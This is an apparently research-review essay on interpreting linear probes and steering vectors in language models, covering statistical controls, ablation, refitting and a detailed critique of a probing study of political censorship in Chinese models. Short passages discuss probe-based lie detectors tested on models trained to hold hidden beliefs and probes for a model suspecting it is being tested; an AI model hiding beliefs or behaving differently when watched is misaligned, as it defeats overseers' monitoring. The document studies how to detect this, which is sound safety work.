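Random directions are more useful when chance alone can produce a high score. Heidari and colleagues also tested whether the probe's score on a prompt predicted how clearly the model's text showed that it suspected it was being tested, as rated by GPT-5.4. For each model they took the strongest correlation at any layer, and for the random directions they also took the highest value over seeds. The fitted direction did worse than the random ones in four of the six models. Random directions reached 0.134 in the model where the fitted direction had its highest correlation, 0.188, which might have looked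 like a modest success without the comparison.

### An untrained model

An untrained model has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the input, so a probe can find differences in them. Comparing probe accuracy on the two models can reject the hypothesis that the prompts and the architecture alone account for the accuracy on the trained model.

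In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) made this comparison for 164 elements of Python in OpenCoder-1.5B. One set of prompts used an element in its grammatical role, such as "for" at the start of a loop. The other set contained the same token elsewhere, for example in a comment or a string. The probes read the hidden state at that token, and each cross-validation fold held out whole types of code structure. Median accuracy was 50% with shuffled labels, 65.3% in the untrained model and 99.8% at the first saved training checkpoint. The prompts and the architecture therefore accounted for about 15 points above chance, and another 35 appeared with training.

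The baseline depends on which part of the model is probed. Wilam tested the units inside the layers for 31 elements and found a median accuracy of 80.2% before the model was trained. If a probe does as well on an untrained model as on the trained one, which can happen in wide networks like those Kutluozen and colleagues simulated, its accuracy is no evidence that the model learned the property.

A gain from training can still come from a confound, because a trained model represents many features more clearly than an untrained one. Wilam found that the two prompt sets for eight statements, including "for" and "while", also differed in the code around the token. The largest difference in how often a neighbouring element appeared ranged from 19 to 68 percentage points across these statements, above the design's limit of 15. Training could have made those neighbouring elements easier to detect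 too.

The 164 contrasts also serve as unrelated-topic controls for one another. At every trained stage tested, between 145 and 148 of them reached at least 99% accuracy, so a score that high for any one element is ordinary. Accuracy barely changed between the first trained stage and the end of training. The distance of held-out prompts from the boundary was more informative. Its median was 3.2 in the untrained model, 13.8 at the first trained stage, 16.5 later and 14.8 at the end.

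### Which explanation each comparison can reject

All the comparisons in the table use held-out scores.

| Comparison | Explanation it can reject | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, with the whole procedure repeated | Luck, including luck in choosing the layer or λ | Any real difference between the prompt sets, including a confound |
| Labels shuffled within positions | The success rate of each position | Other features, such as the difficulty of the question |
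| One random label per word or template | Memorisation of repeated items | A confound that recurs across different items |
| Unrelated topic with matched prompts | Any ordinary change of topic would score as high | A stronger confound in the main prompts |
| Random direction | Any direction would separate the groups | A confound, or an accidental match between the fitted direction and the test groups |
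| Untrained model | The prompts and the architecture alone | A confound that training makes easier to read |

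## Testing whether the model uses the direction the probe found

A probe can generalise well even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe found. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and both are 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A probe that uses only the first coordinate will be right about every new request. If the later layers use only the second, changing the first has no effect on the model's reply. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) calls information decodable when a probe can predict a label from a hidden state, and distinguishes this from evidence that the model uses the information.

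To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, researchers change the hidden states along that direction while the model runs and measure the effect on its output.

### Removing a direction and adding it

Let u be the probe's weight vector divided by its own length. Removing the direction, often called ablation, subtracts the part of the hidden state h that lies along u:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

With h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), h·u is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6u from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to u. If the model then does worse at a task, the subtracted part affected its answers.

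Adding the direction, often called steering, moves every hidden state by the same amount:

h′ = h + αu

The strength α sets the length of the step. If the output shifts towards the property the probe detects, the direction can influence that behaviour.

Each intervention needs a control of equal size along a random direction. For addition, the control uses the same α, because a large enough step in almost any direction will disrupt the output. For removal, the size depends on how much the hidden states vary along u, which is usually more than they vary along a random direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, therefore drew 10,000 random directions for each model and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. Removing one of these hardly ever affected the model, so the amount of variance removed could not explain the damage from removing the probe's direction.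 As with held-out scores, having a larger effect than random directions does not rule out a confound.

Removing a probe's direction can be an uninformative test if the probe was fitted on standardised hidden states. Converting the direction back to the original scale means dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. If two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 and both weights are 1, the converted weights are 0.1 and 10. The direction then lies almost entirely along the coordinate that hardly varies, so removing it changes the hidden states very little. Jiang found a case like this in Mamba-130M, a small language model fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The hidden states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing the direction barely affected the model's performance, but because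 the removal changed so little, this result isn't evidence about whether the model uses the information.

### Why removing one direction does not test necessity

Removing a direction does not always delete the information from the layer. Researchers often take a large drop in performance after removal as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it does not, but Jiang points out that both conclusions assume the information is gone. In the example with two identical coordinates, removing the first leaves the second intact, so a new probe can still label every request correctly. Performance collapses if the later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second, even though the information is still in the layer in both cases.

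The main experiments used four-layer models with 128 coordinates per hidden state. Jiang trained five kinds of network, including a transformer and two versions of Mamba, to track three things: whether a count was odd or even, the order of three objects as they were rearranged, and how deeply brackets were nested. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations four times. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the changed hidden states. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For the transformer on brackets, probe accuracy stayed at 100%, although removing the direction reduced the model's task accuracy by about a third.

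On the other two tasks, the main text reports that removing one direction reduced performance by 0 to 4.9%. An appendix reports reductions of 19% and 32% for two of the odd-or-even models, so it is unclear how harmless these removals were. The refitting result does not depend on how harmless they were, because it concerns the information left in the layer.

The result can also depend on which layer is tested. On brackets, probes on the four-layer Mamba reached 100% at both of the last two layers. Removing the direction at the earlier of these reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 12–14%, but removing it at the last layer had no effect on accuracy. Jiang's rule is to use the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a point of the best. Ties are even more likely with a small test set, where probes at several layers may all score perfectly.

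### Refitting when prompts are few

Refitting a probe on the same 48 prompts can wrongly suggest that removing a direction erased the information. Removing the difference between the two group averages makes them identical, so a mean-difference probe refitted on those prompts has weights of zero and performs at chance on new prompts, however much information remains. A ridge probe has a similar problem when d is much larger than n.

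In the isotropic model with n = 48, d = 4,096 and s = 5, the fitted direction is about 62 degrees from the true one, so removing the fitted direction lowers s only to 4.4. A new probe fitted on 48 other prompts after the removal would still be about 97% accurate. The refit therefore needs its own training prompts and a third set for testing. Jiang avoided this difficulty by having thousands of training sequences for hidden states with only 128 coordinates.

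The same calculation weakens any conclusion drawn from finding that removing the probe's direction has no effect. If that direction captures only part of the difference between the groups, the model may be using the rest.

### Removing every direction a probe can find

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection instead of removing a single direction. This existing method fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang then removed all of these directions together while the model ran. The control was to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

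The table shows averages over four training runs. The relative drop is the accuracy lost divided by how far the original accuracy was above chance. For example, a model that falls from 95% to 59% on a two-way task, where chance is 50%, has lost 36 of 45 points, a relative drop of 0.80.

| Model and task | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative drop | Drop with random subspace |
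|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer Mamba-2, odd or even | 66 of 128 | 52% (50%) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Four-layer Mamba, odd or even | 72 of 128 | 51% (50%) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Four-layer Mamba-2, rearrangements | 77 of 128 | 18% (17%) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Four-layer transformer, brackets | 100 of 128 | 31% (9%) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, odd or even | 140 of 768 | 54% (50%) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, odd or even | 255 of 768 | 64% (50%) | 0.89 | 0.01 |

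For the first two tasks, the comparison with random subspaces is convincing. A random subspace of 66 dimensions out of 128 contains about half of the variance on average, and removing it did not hurt Mamba-2's performance. On brackets, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions without removing all the information, and removing that many arbitrary directions also damaged performance. The contrast was clearer with 32 directions, at 0.83 for the transformer against 0.04 for a random subspace.

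In one of the four Mamba runs on the odd-or-even task, removing 23 directions lowered the new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the model still solved the task. It may have encoded the answer in a nonlinear form, which this method does not remove. In the two larger models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, most removals were incomplete, and results varied widely between runs. A large drop in task performance shows that the model cannot do the task without the removed directions, but the computation may still happen in other directions that partly overlap with them.

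The model did not always depend most on a probe's direction at the layer where the probe was most accurate. On brackets, the probe for Mamba-130M was 99.0% accurate at the last layer, but removing its direction there caused a relative drop of only 0.007. Four layers earlier, the drop was 0.46.

### Truth probes and a scholar from 1500

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tests whether the direction found by a truth probe determines what a model asserts. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41–89% of the falsehoods believed at that time were true, compared with 3–6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores on these statements also moved towards "true".

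If the persona changed the answers through the truth directions, removing those directions should have brought the answers back towards normal, but it reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%. For a persona that raised agreement from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would leave agreement at about 57%. Ghosh also fitted a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the effect.

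Ghosh concludes that some other feature produced by the persona is responsible. The results show that the answers depend little on the particular directions removed. They are weaker evidence that truth plays no part, because the models could be getting the same information from other directions, as in Jiang's experiments. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect occurs in at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism. The results cover only linear probes.

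In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The models asserted their characters' false beliefs, but truth probes' scores for those beliefs barely moved towards "true". The researchers caution that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

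### One vector that steers for four tasks

Successful steering does not by itself show that a direction stands for one concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the idea that language models represent concepts as directions. That idea often leads people to assume that a longer step along a direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

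Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model for any one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on the vector's strength α. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third one.

For example, suppose one unit in a later layer is active only when a certain coordinate is between 1 and 3, and another only when it is between 4 and 6. If the coordinate starts at zero, adding 2 activates the first unit and adding 5 activates the second. A linear probe's score would rise steadily as the coordinate increased from 0 to 5, without showing that a different unit had become active.

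Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, and a vector with thousands of coordinates can satisfy many requirements at once, just as a probe can fit many arbitrary labels. The result therefore does not show that a direction fitted to ordinary labelled prompts will behave this way. Hewitt replies to this objection that vectors found by gradient descent often steer better than differences between group averages, and that nobody has given a good reason to call those differences more natural. The reply leaves open how a typical probe would behave, but the experiment does show that successful steering at one strength does not prove that a direction has a single meaning. A researcher who wants to claim a single meaning should at least try several strengths and check for effects on unrelated behaviour.

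The test's result can also depend on which behaviour is measured. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions that changed what models said about their appetite for risk were largely separate from those that changed what they did in risk-taking tasks. A direction that changes questionnaire answers may therefore have little effect on decisions.

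### The evidence in favour of linear directions

Hewitt accepts that models have a surprising amount of linear structure, that linear probes and steering often work, and that some directions may really be linear. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better when a dataset's positive and negative hidden states were further apart, and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Its results suggest that steering is unreliable when a model has no coherent direction for the behaviour.

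Individual neurons, the units inside a layer, provide more evidence. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its vector kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. *Part 2* (2026) reports that these vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do. These findings are compatible with Hewitt's result, since ordinary training may produce many vectors with a fairly stable meaning even though a search can find others without one.

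Other results are less favourable. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break hidden states into many simpler components. The feature for the intended concept was among the 20 best matches in at most 0.4% of cases. The autoencoder may partly explain this, since its features only estimate what the model represents. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) notes that the same vector can work on one input and fail on another, which is hard to explain if a concept has one direction that works on every input.

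### When held-out performance is enough

A probe used only as a detector does not need a causal test, because a direction can be a reliable sign of the property even if the model never uses it. Testing the probe on suitable new prompts would measure its error rate, which intervening on the direction would not do.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluated lie detectors in this way, including two based on probes. When they prompted 31 models to lie, the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the researchers had verified from the models' written reasoning. Both probes did much worse on these models. Only a language model that read the reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. This was partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible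 in the reasoning.

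## A 48-prompt study checked step by step

Language models from Chinese developers often refuse questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, or answer them in the government's terms. Frank used this censorship to study how a model's hidden states relate to its replies. The study has 24 politically sensitive prompts on six topics: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and Covid. Each prompt has a control that asks an equivalent question about something the party does not treat as sensitive.

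Frank ran all 48 prompts through nine models with 3.8 to 9.4 billion parameters, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenBMB and Microsoft. A ridge classifier with λ = 1 learned to separate the two groups using the last token's hidden state at about 12 layers per model. Frank did not try other values of λ.

### Perfect scores for every set of labels

Training accuracy was 100% for all nine models at every probed layer. In Qwen3-8B, Frank fitted the same classifier to three non-political contrasts: food against technology, science against history, and geography against music. Training accuracy was again 100% at all 12 probed layers. It was also 100% for 200 random shuffles of the political labels from layer 3 onward.

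Cover's theorem leads us to expect this with 48 prompts and 4,096 coordinates. The shuffles also make the unrelated topics redundant as a test of training accuracy, because a classifier that can fit random labels can also fit labels for food and technology. Frank rightly concludes that training accuracy is uninformative here. Frank also concludes that models do not specially encode political content, but this does not follow, because a score of 100% on every labelling cannot show whether they do.

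In six-fold cross-validation with equal numbers of each label in every fold, accuracy on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while accuracy on the real labels was 73–100% across the eight models tested. The two groups of hidden states therefore differ in some way that carries over to held-out prompts.

### Leaving out one topic at a time

Frank next tested the classifier on each of the six topics in turn, after training it on the other five. The method section lists 24 prompts, not 48: four Tiananmen prompts with four controls, two of each for Tibet, for Xinjiang and for Xi Jinping, and one of each for Hong Kong and for Covid.

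The scores show that the real folds were larger than listed. Two models scored 94% on Tiananmen and another scored 81%. Neither score is possible with eight test prompts, but 15 and 13 correct out of 16 round to these percentages. Qwen3-8B scored 62.5% on Tibet in some early layers, which is possible with eight test prompts but not with four. Doubling every number in the list fits all the reported scores and brings the total to 48, so the listed numbers are probably half the real ones.

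With the doubled sizes, we can work out how many prompts each model's probe got wrong at its best layer. The last column gives the average over layers from 40% to 75% of the model's depth, a range Frank fixed in advance.

| Model | Average at best layer | Wrong prompts, of 48 | Average over preset band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0 | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 0 | within 6 points of best |
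| GLM-Z1-9B | 100% | 0 | within 6 points of best |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 1 | within 6 points of best |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 1 | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 1 | 96.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 4 | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 3 or 4 | within 6 points of best |

The top six models differ by at most one prompt. Qwen3-8B has a lower average than Phi-4-mini only because its one mistake was in a smaller fold. The average counts every topic equally, so a mistake lowers it by 1.0 point among the 16 Tiananmen prompts, 2.1 among the eight on Xinjiang, and 4.2 among the four on Hong Kong.

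Frank reads more into these differences than they can support. GLM-Z1 is a version of GLM-4 with extra training in reasoning, and Frank infers from its higher score that this training sharpens the model's encoding of political content. But the two scores differ by only four prompts. Even if the prompts are independent, an exact paired test gives a two-sided p of 0.125, and the comparison involves only one pair of models.

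Frank also argues that the perfect scores are not an artefact of the small sample, because some models scored below 100% and the three perfect models had bootstrap intervals of zero width. But a bootstrap interval always has zero width when every answer is correct, and the exact 95% interval for 48 out of 48 runs from 92.6% to 100%. The imperfect scores show that success was not automatic, but they don't show what the probes responded to, since a probe that relied on a confound could also make a few mistakes.

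### The choice of layer

The best layer is the one with the highest held-out average, so Frank used the same scores to choose the layer and to measure its accuracy. He acknowledges this and reports the average accuracy over the preset band as a check. For six models, the band average is within six points of the best layer, so choosing the layer this way did little harm. For Phi-4-mini and GLM-4, accuracy is about 16 points lower over the band than at the best layer.

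Frank explains both gaps by saying that the best layer comes very late in the model. This is true of Phi-4-mini, whose best layer is 30 of 32, but not of GLM-4, whose best layer is 12 of 40, before the band. One of the tables also contains an error, since they list Qwen3.5-9B as having 16 layers but give layer 24 as its best.

The band averages are probably a little low, because they mix good layers with poor ones. Choosing the layer using the five training topics each time would give a fairer figure. Still, 78.8% is well above chance, so the main finding holds for these two models, though more weakly.

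The results from the two kinds of cross-validation are harder to reconcile. Frank puts the gap between real and shuffled labels on the stratified folds at about 20 points for Phi-4-mini and GLM-4, so the real labels scored a little over 70%. Leaving out a whole topic should be harder, yet it gave 99.0% and 94.8%. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Another possible cause is that ordinary stratified folds can split matched pairs, which lowers accuracy, whereas leaving out a topic keeps each pair together.

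### Political sensitivity or China

Frank concludes from the held-out scores that the models encode a general concept of political sensitivity. A simpler explanation is that the probes detect whether a prompt is about China. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a follow-up that extends the prompts to 120 pairs, uses controls that share the sensitive prompts' sentence structure but concern subjects outside China. "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" is paired with a question about the Berlin Wall, and "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" with the same question about Vladimir Putin. A probe that detects China would pass on every held-out topic, because all six topics concern China.

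Many of these controls are also politically sensitive in the ordinary sense, so the contrast cannot isolate sensitivity in general. Frank says in the follow-up that the pairing targets what is specific to China. The set has no harmless questions about China, so a probe for subjects that the Communist Party censors would give the same results on it as a probe for anything Chinese.

A probe could beat a word-counting baseline just by connecting an unfamiliar word such as "Lhasa" with China, so comparing the two would be inconclusive.

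The results also don't show that held-out success is specific to political content. The three unrelated contrasts had only 16 prompts each, and Frank reports only their training accuracy. A food-versus-technology probe trained without any baking questions might also reach 98% when tested on them.

In the follow-up, Frank describes the probe result more narrowly, as showing that political sensitivity is linearly decodable in the four models compared. In both papers, Frank denies that the models share a direction for it. The follow-up also reports that accuracy with shuffled labels fell to chance in the leave-one-category-out test, whereas the original study reports that result for the stratified folds.

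### Eight prompt pairs or 120

Frank also asked whether models handle political content and harmful requests in related ways. The political direction is the average hidden state of the sensitive prompts minus that of the controls. The safety direction is the same difference for harmful and harmless requests. Frank first estimated the safety direction from eight pairs of requests and later from 120, and the cosine similarity between the two directions changed completely:

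| Model | Safety direction from 8 pairs | From 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| GLM-4-9B, layer 6 | −0.11 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, middle layers | 0.14 to 0.45 | at most 0.06 |

In Yi, a model from 01.AI that Frank used only for this comparison, the two directions looked nearly the same based on the earlier figure but look unrelated based on the later one. Frank attributes the early figures to noise and recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs to compare directions.

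Sample size cannot be the whole explanation. Frank drew random subsets of different sizes from the larger collection. With eight pairs, Yi's confidence interval was only 0.10 wide, so an interval around 0.06 would not reach 0.83. GLM-4's was 0.50 wide, which is still too narrow to include both −0.11 and 0.93. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions also tends to pull a cosine similarity towards zero, so it is unlikely to have produced a value as high as 0.83.

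The original eight pairs probably differed in kind from the larger set of 120. The eight covered cybersecurity, violence and social engineering. The 120 added fraud, drugs and misinformation, and took half of their harmful requests from HarmBench. A difference in length or phrasing that happened to appear in both the eight pairs and the political prompts could have made the two directions look alike.

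The choice of political prompts also mattered. When Frank replaced the original 24 with 24 that covered more topics and ranged from neutral to provocative, GLM-4's similarity at layer 6 dropped from 0.93 to 0.16. The number of prompts was the same, so collecting more of the original kind would not have revealed the problem. This agrees with Noël's finding that directions depend much more on the wording of a contrast than on the number of tasks.

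The political direction was much more stable in some models than in others. When Frank resampled the 48 prompts, the new directions in Qwen3-8B had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original from layer 12 onward. The similarity was 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi-4-mini and 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM-4. Frank suggests that the direction is better defined in models whose training installed political censorship, and rules out a difference in separability because all the models had 100% training accuracy. But the test with shuffled labels had already shown that training accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the groups are. Phi-4-mini and GLM-4 also have the two lowest band averages, so their directions may be less stable because their groups overlap more.

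The results of behavioural tests also changed with sample size. Frank measured how much more often models censored questions about China than matched questions about Western countries. For Moonshot's Kimi-K2, the difference was 88 percentage points with eight prompts and 9 points with 32. For Baidu's ERNIE, it went from −50 to +74 points.

### What the interventions found

Frank tested whether the political direction affects behaviour by changing the hidden states of four models while they answered. The formula is h′ = h − α(h·v)v, where v is the direction scaled to length 1. Setting α = 1 removes the direction, but the main series of tests on Qwen3-8B used values from 2 to 20. Frank calls this ablation, but it is steering, because these values reverse the sign of the part of the hidden state along the direction. At α = 2 that part keeps its size, and at α = 8 it becomes seven times as large.

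Qwen3-8B stopped refusing under this treatment but gave wrong answers, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. Frank reports that 72% of responses contained a wrong event or date, but the detailed figures are 39% and 20%, which add up to 59%. Including the 14% of responses that lost the topic brings the total to 73%. Frank infers that the direction in this model is entangled with factual knowledge.

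The size and sign of the intervention suggest another interpretation. The political direction runs from the control prompts to the sensitive ones, so reversing it pushes a question about Tiananmen towards questions about events in other countries. If the direction mostly represents China, we would expect mistakes like Pearl Harbor whether or not the model stores its facts and its censorship policy together.

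For the other three models, Frank reports that the intervention removed censorship and produced accurate answers. But when humans coded the responses, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. Changes that small could easily be due to chance.

As controls, Frank used directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction. None of them changed any model's refusal rate by more than 8.3 percentage points, while the political direction reportedly eliminated refusals. But most models had few refusals to eliminate. DeepSeek-R1 refused only two of 48 prompts, and one of the control directions also changed that count by two. Qwen3-8B refused 17 of 72, which makes it a better test. In that model, a direction fitted only on Tiananmen prompts stopped the refusals on that topic, but one fitted on a broader set lowered the overall rate only from 23.6%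 to about 18%.

The Tiananmen test had a leak, because half of the prompts used to choose α were also used to measure the result. Frank considers this solved by a repeat with separate prompts, but in that repeat the model refused none of the ten test prompts even without the intervention, so the intervention had no refusals to remove. With the intervention at two of the six layers, the model refused one prompt that it had previously answered.

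The study's comparison of unmodified replies is stronger. Human reviewers read 128 answers to sensitive questions in Chinese. They found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, while 88% of GLM-4's were accurate. The probes did well on both models, so what they detect does not determine the reply. Frank also found that the Qwen3.5 models refused none of 16 such questions, but an automated judge gave them the highest possible score for following the party's line, so counting refusals alone would miss the censorship. On a related task, the same judge labelled 43 responses evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14 of them.

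### Four levels of evidence

Frank proposes ranking claims based on probes by the strongest evidence behind them:

1. Separability: a probe fits its training labels.
2. Generalisation: a probe trained on some categories works on an omitted one.
3. Causal intervention: removing the direction changes the model's behaviour.
4. Failure-mode analysis: the way the model fails after the removal indicates what the direction encodes.

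Asking researchers to state which level they have reached is a good idea, and the step from the first level to the second is the most useful part of the scheme. But Frank claims too much for both levels. Separability doesn't show that the model distinguishes the categories, because shuffled labels are separable too. A confound present in every category also passes the second level, so passing it doesn't show that the model has a general concept.

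The higher levels test different things from the lower ones, so they are not simply stronger versions of them. A monitor needs the second level but not the third. A direction can also change a model's behaviour because it encodes a confound, in which case reaching the third level does not make up for a weakness at the second. Results at the fourth level depend on the strength of the intervention, α. If α is too large, the errors may be due more to that strength than to what the direction encodes, as the Pearl Harbor answers illustrate. Each level therefore needs its own controls, which the ranking leaves out.

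### The tests that are missing

Five additions would settle most of the open points:

- **Harmless questions about China.** Score the existing probes on 24 of these, such as how to cook a regional dish or which river is the longest. If the probes label nearly all of them sensitive, they detect China. If they label nearly all of them as controls, Frank's interpretation becomes much more plausible.
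- **An unrelated contrast of equal size.** Expand food and technology to 24 prompts each, with six subtopics in the same proportions as the political topics, and leave out one subtopic at a time. A score in the high nineties would make the political result ordinary.
- **A layer chosen without the test topic.** For both contrasts, select the layer using the five training topics, report the number of correct prompts in each fold, and repeat everything with the labels swapped at random within pairs.
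- **The original eight safety pairs again.** Compare their direction with directions from random sets of eight taken from the 120, at the same layer. If the original pairs fall far outside the range, their content caused the change in the cosine similarities.
- **A true removal.** Set α to 1 and use a few dozen new prompts that the model refuses beforehand. Random directions along which the hidden states vary equally would serve as the control.

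The first three need no changes to the models, and they need only 56 new prompts because Frank already has 16 on food and technology. They would test the claim that the probes detect political sensitivity, which the rest of the study depends on.
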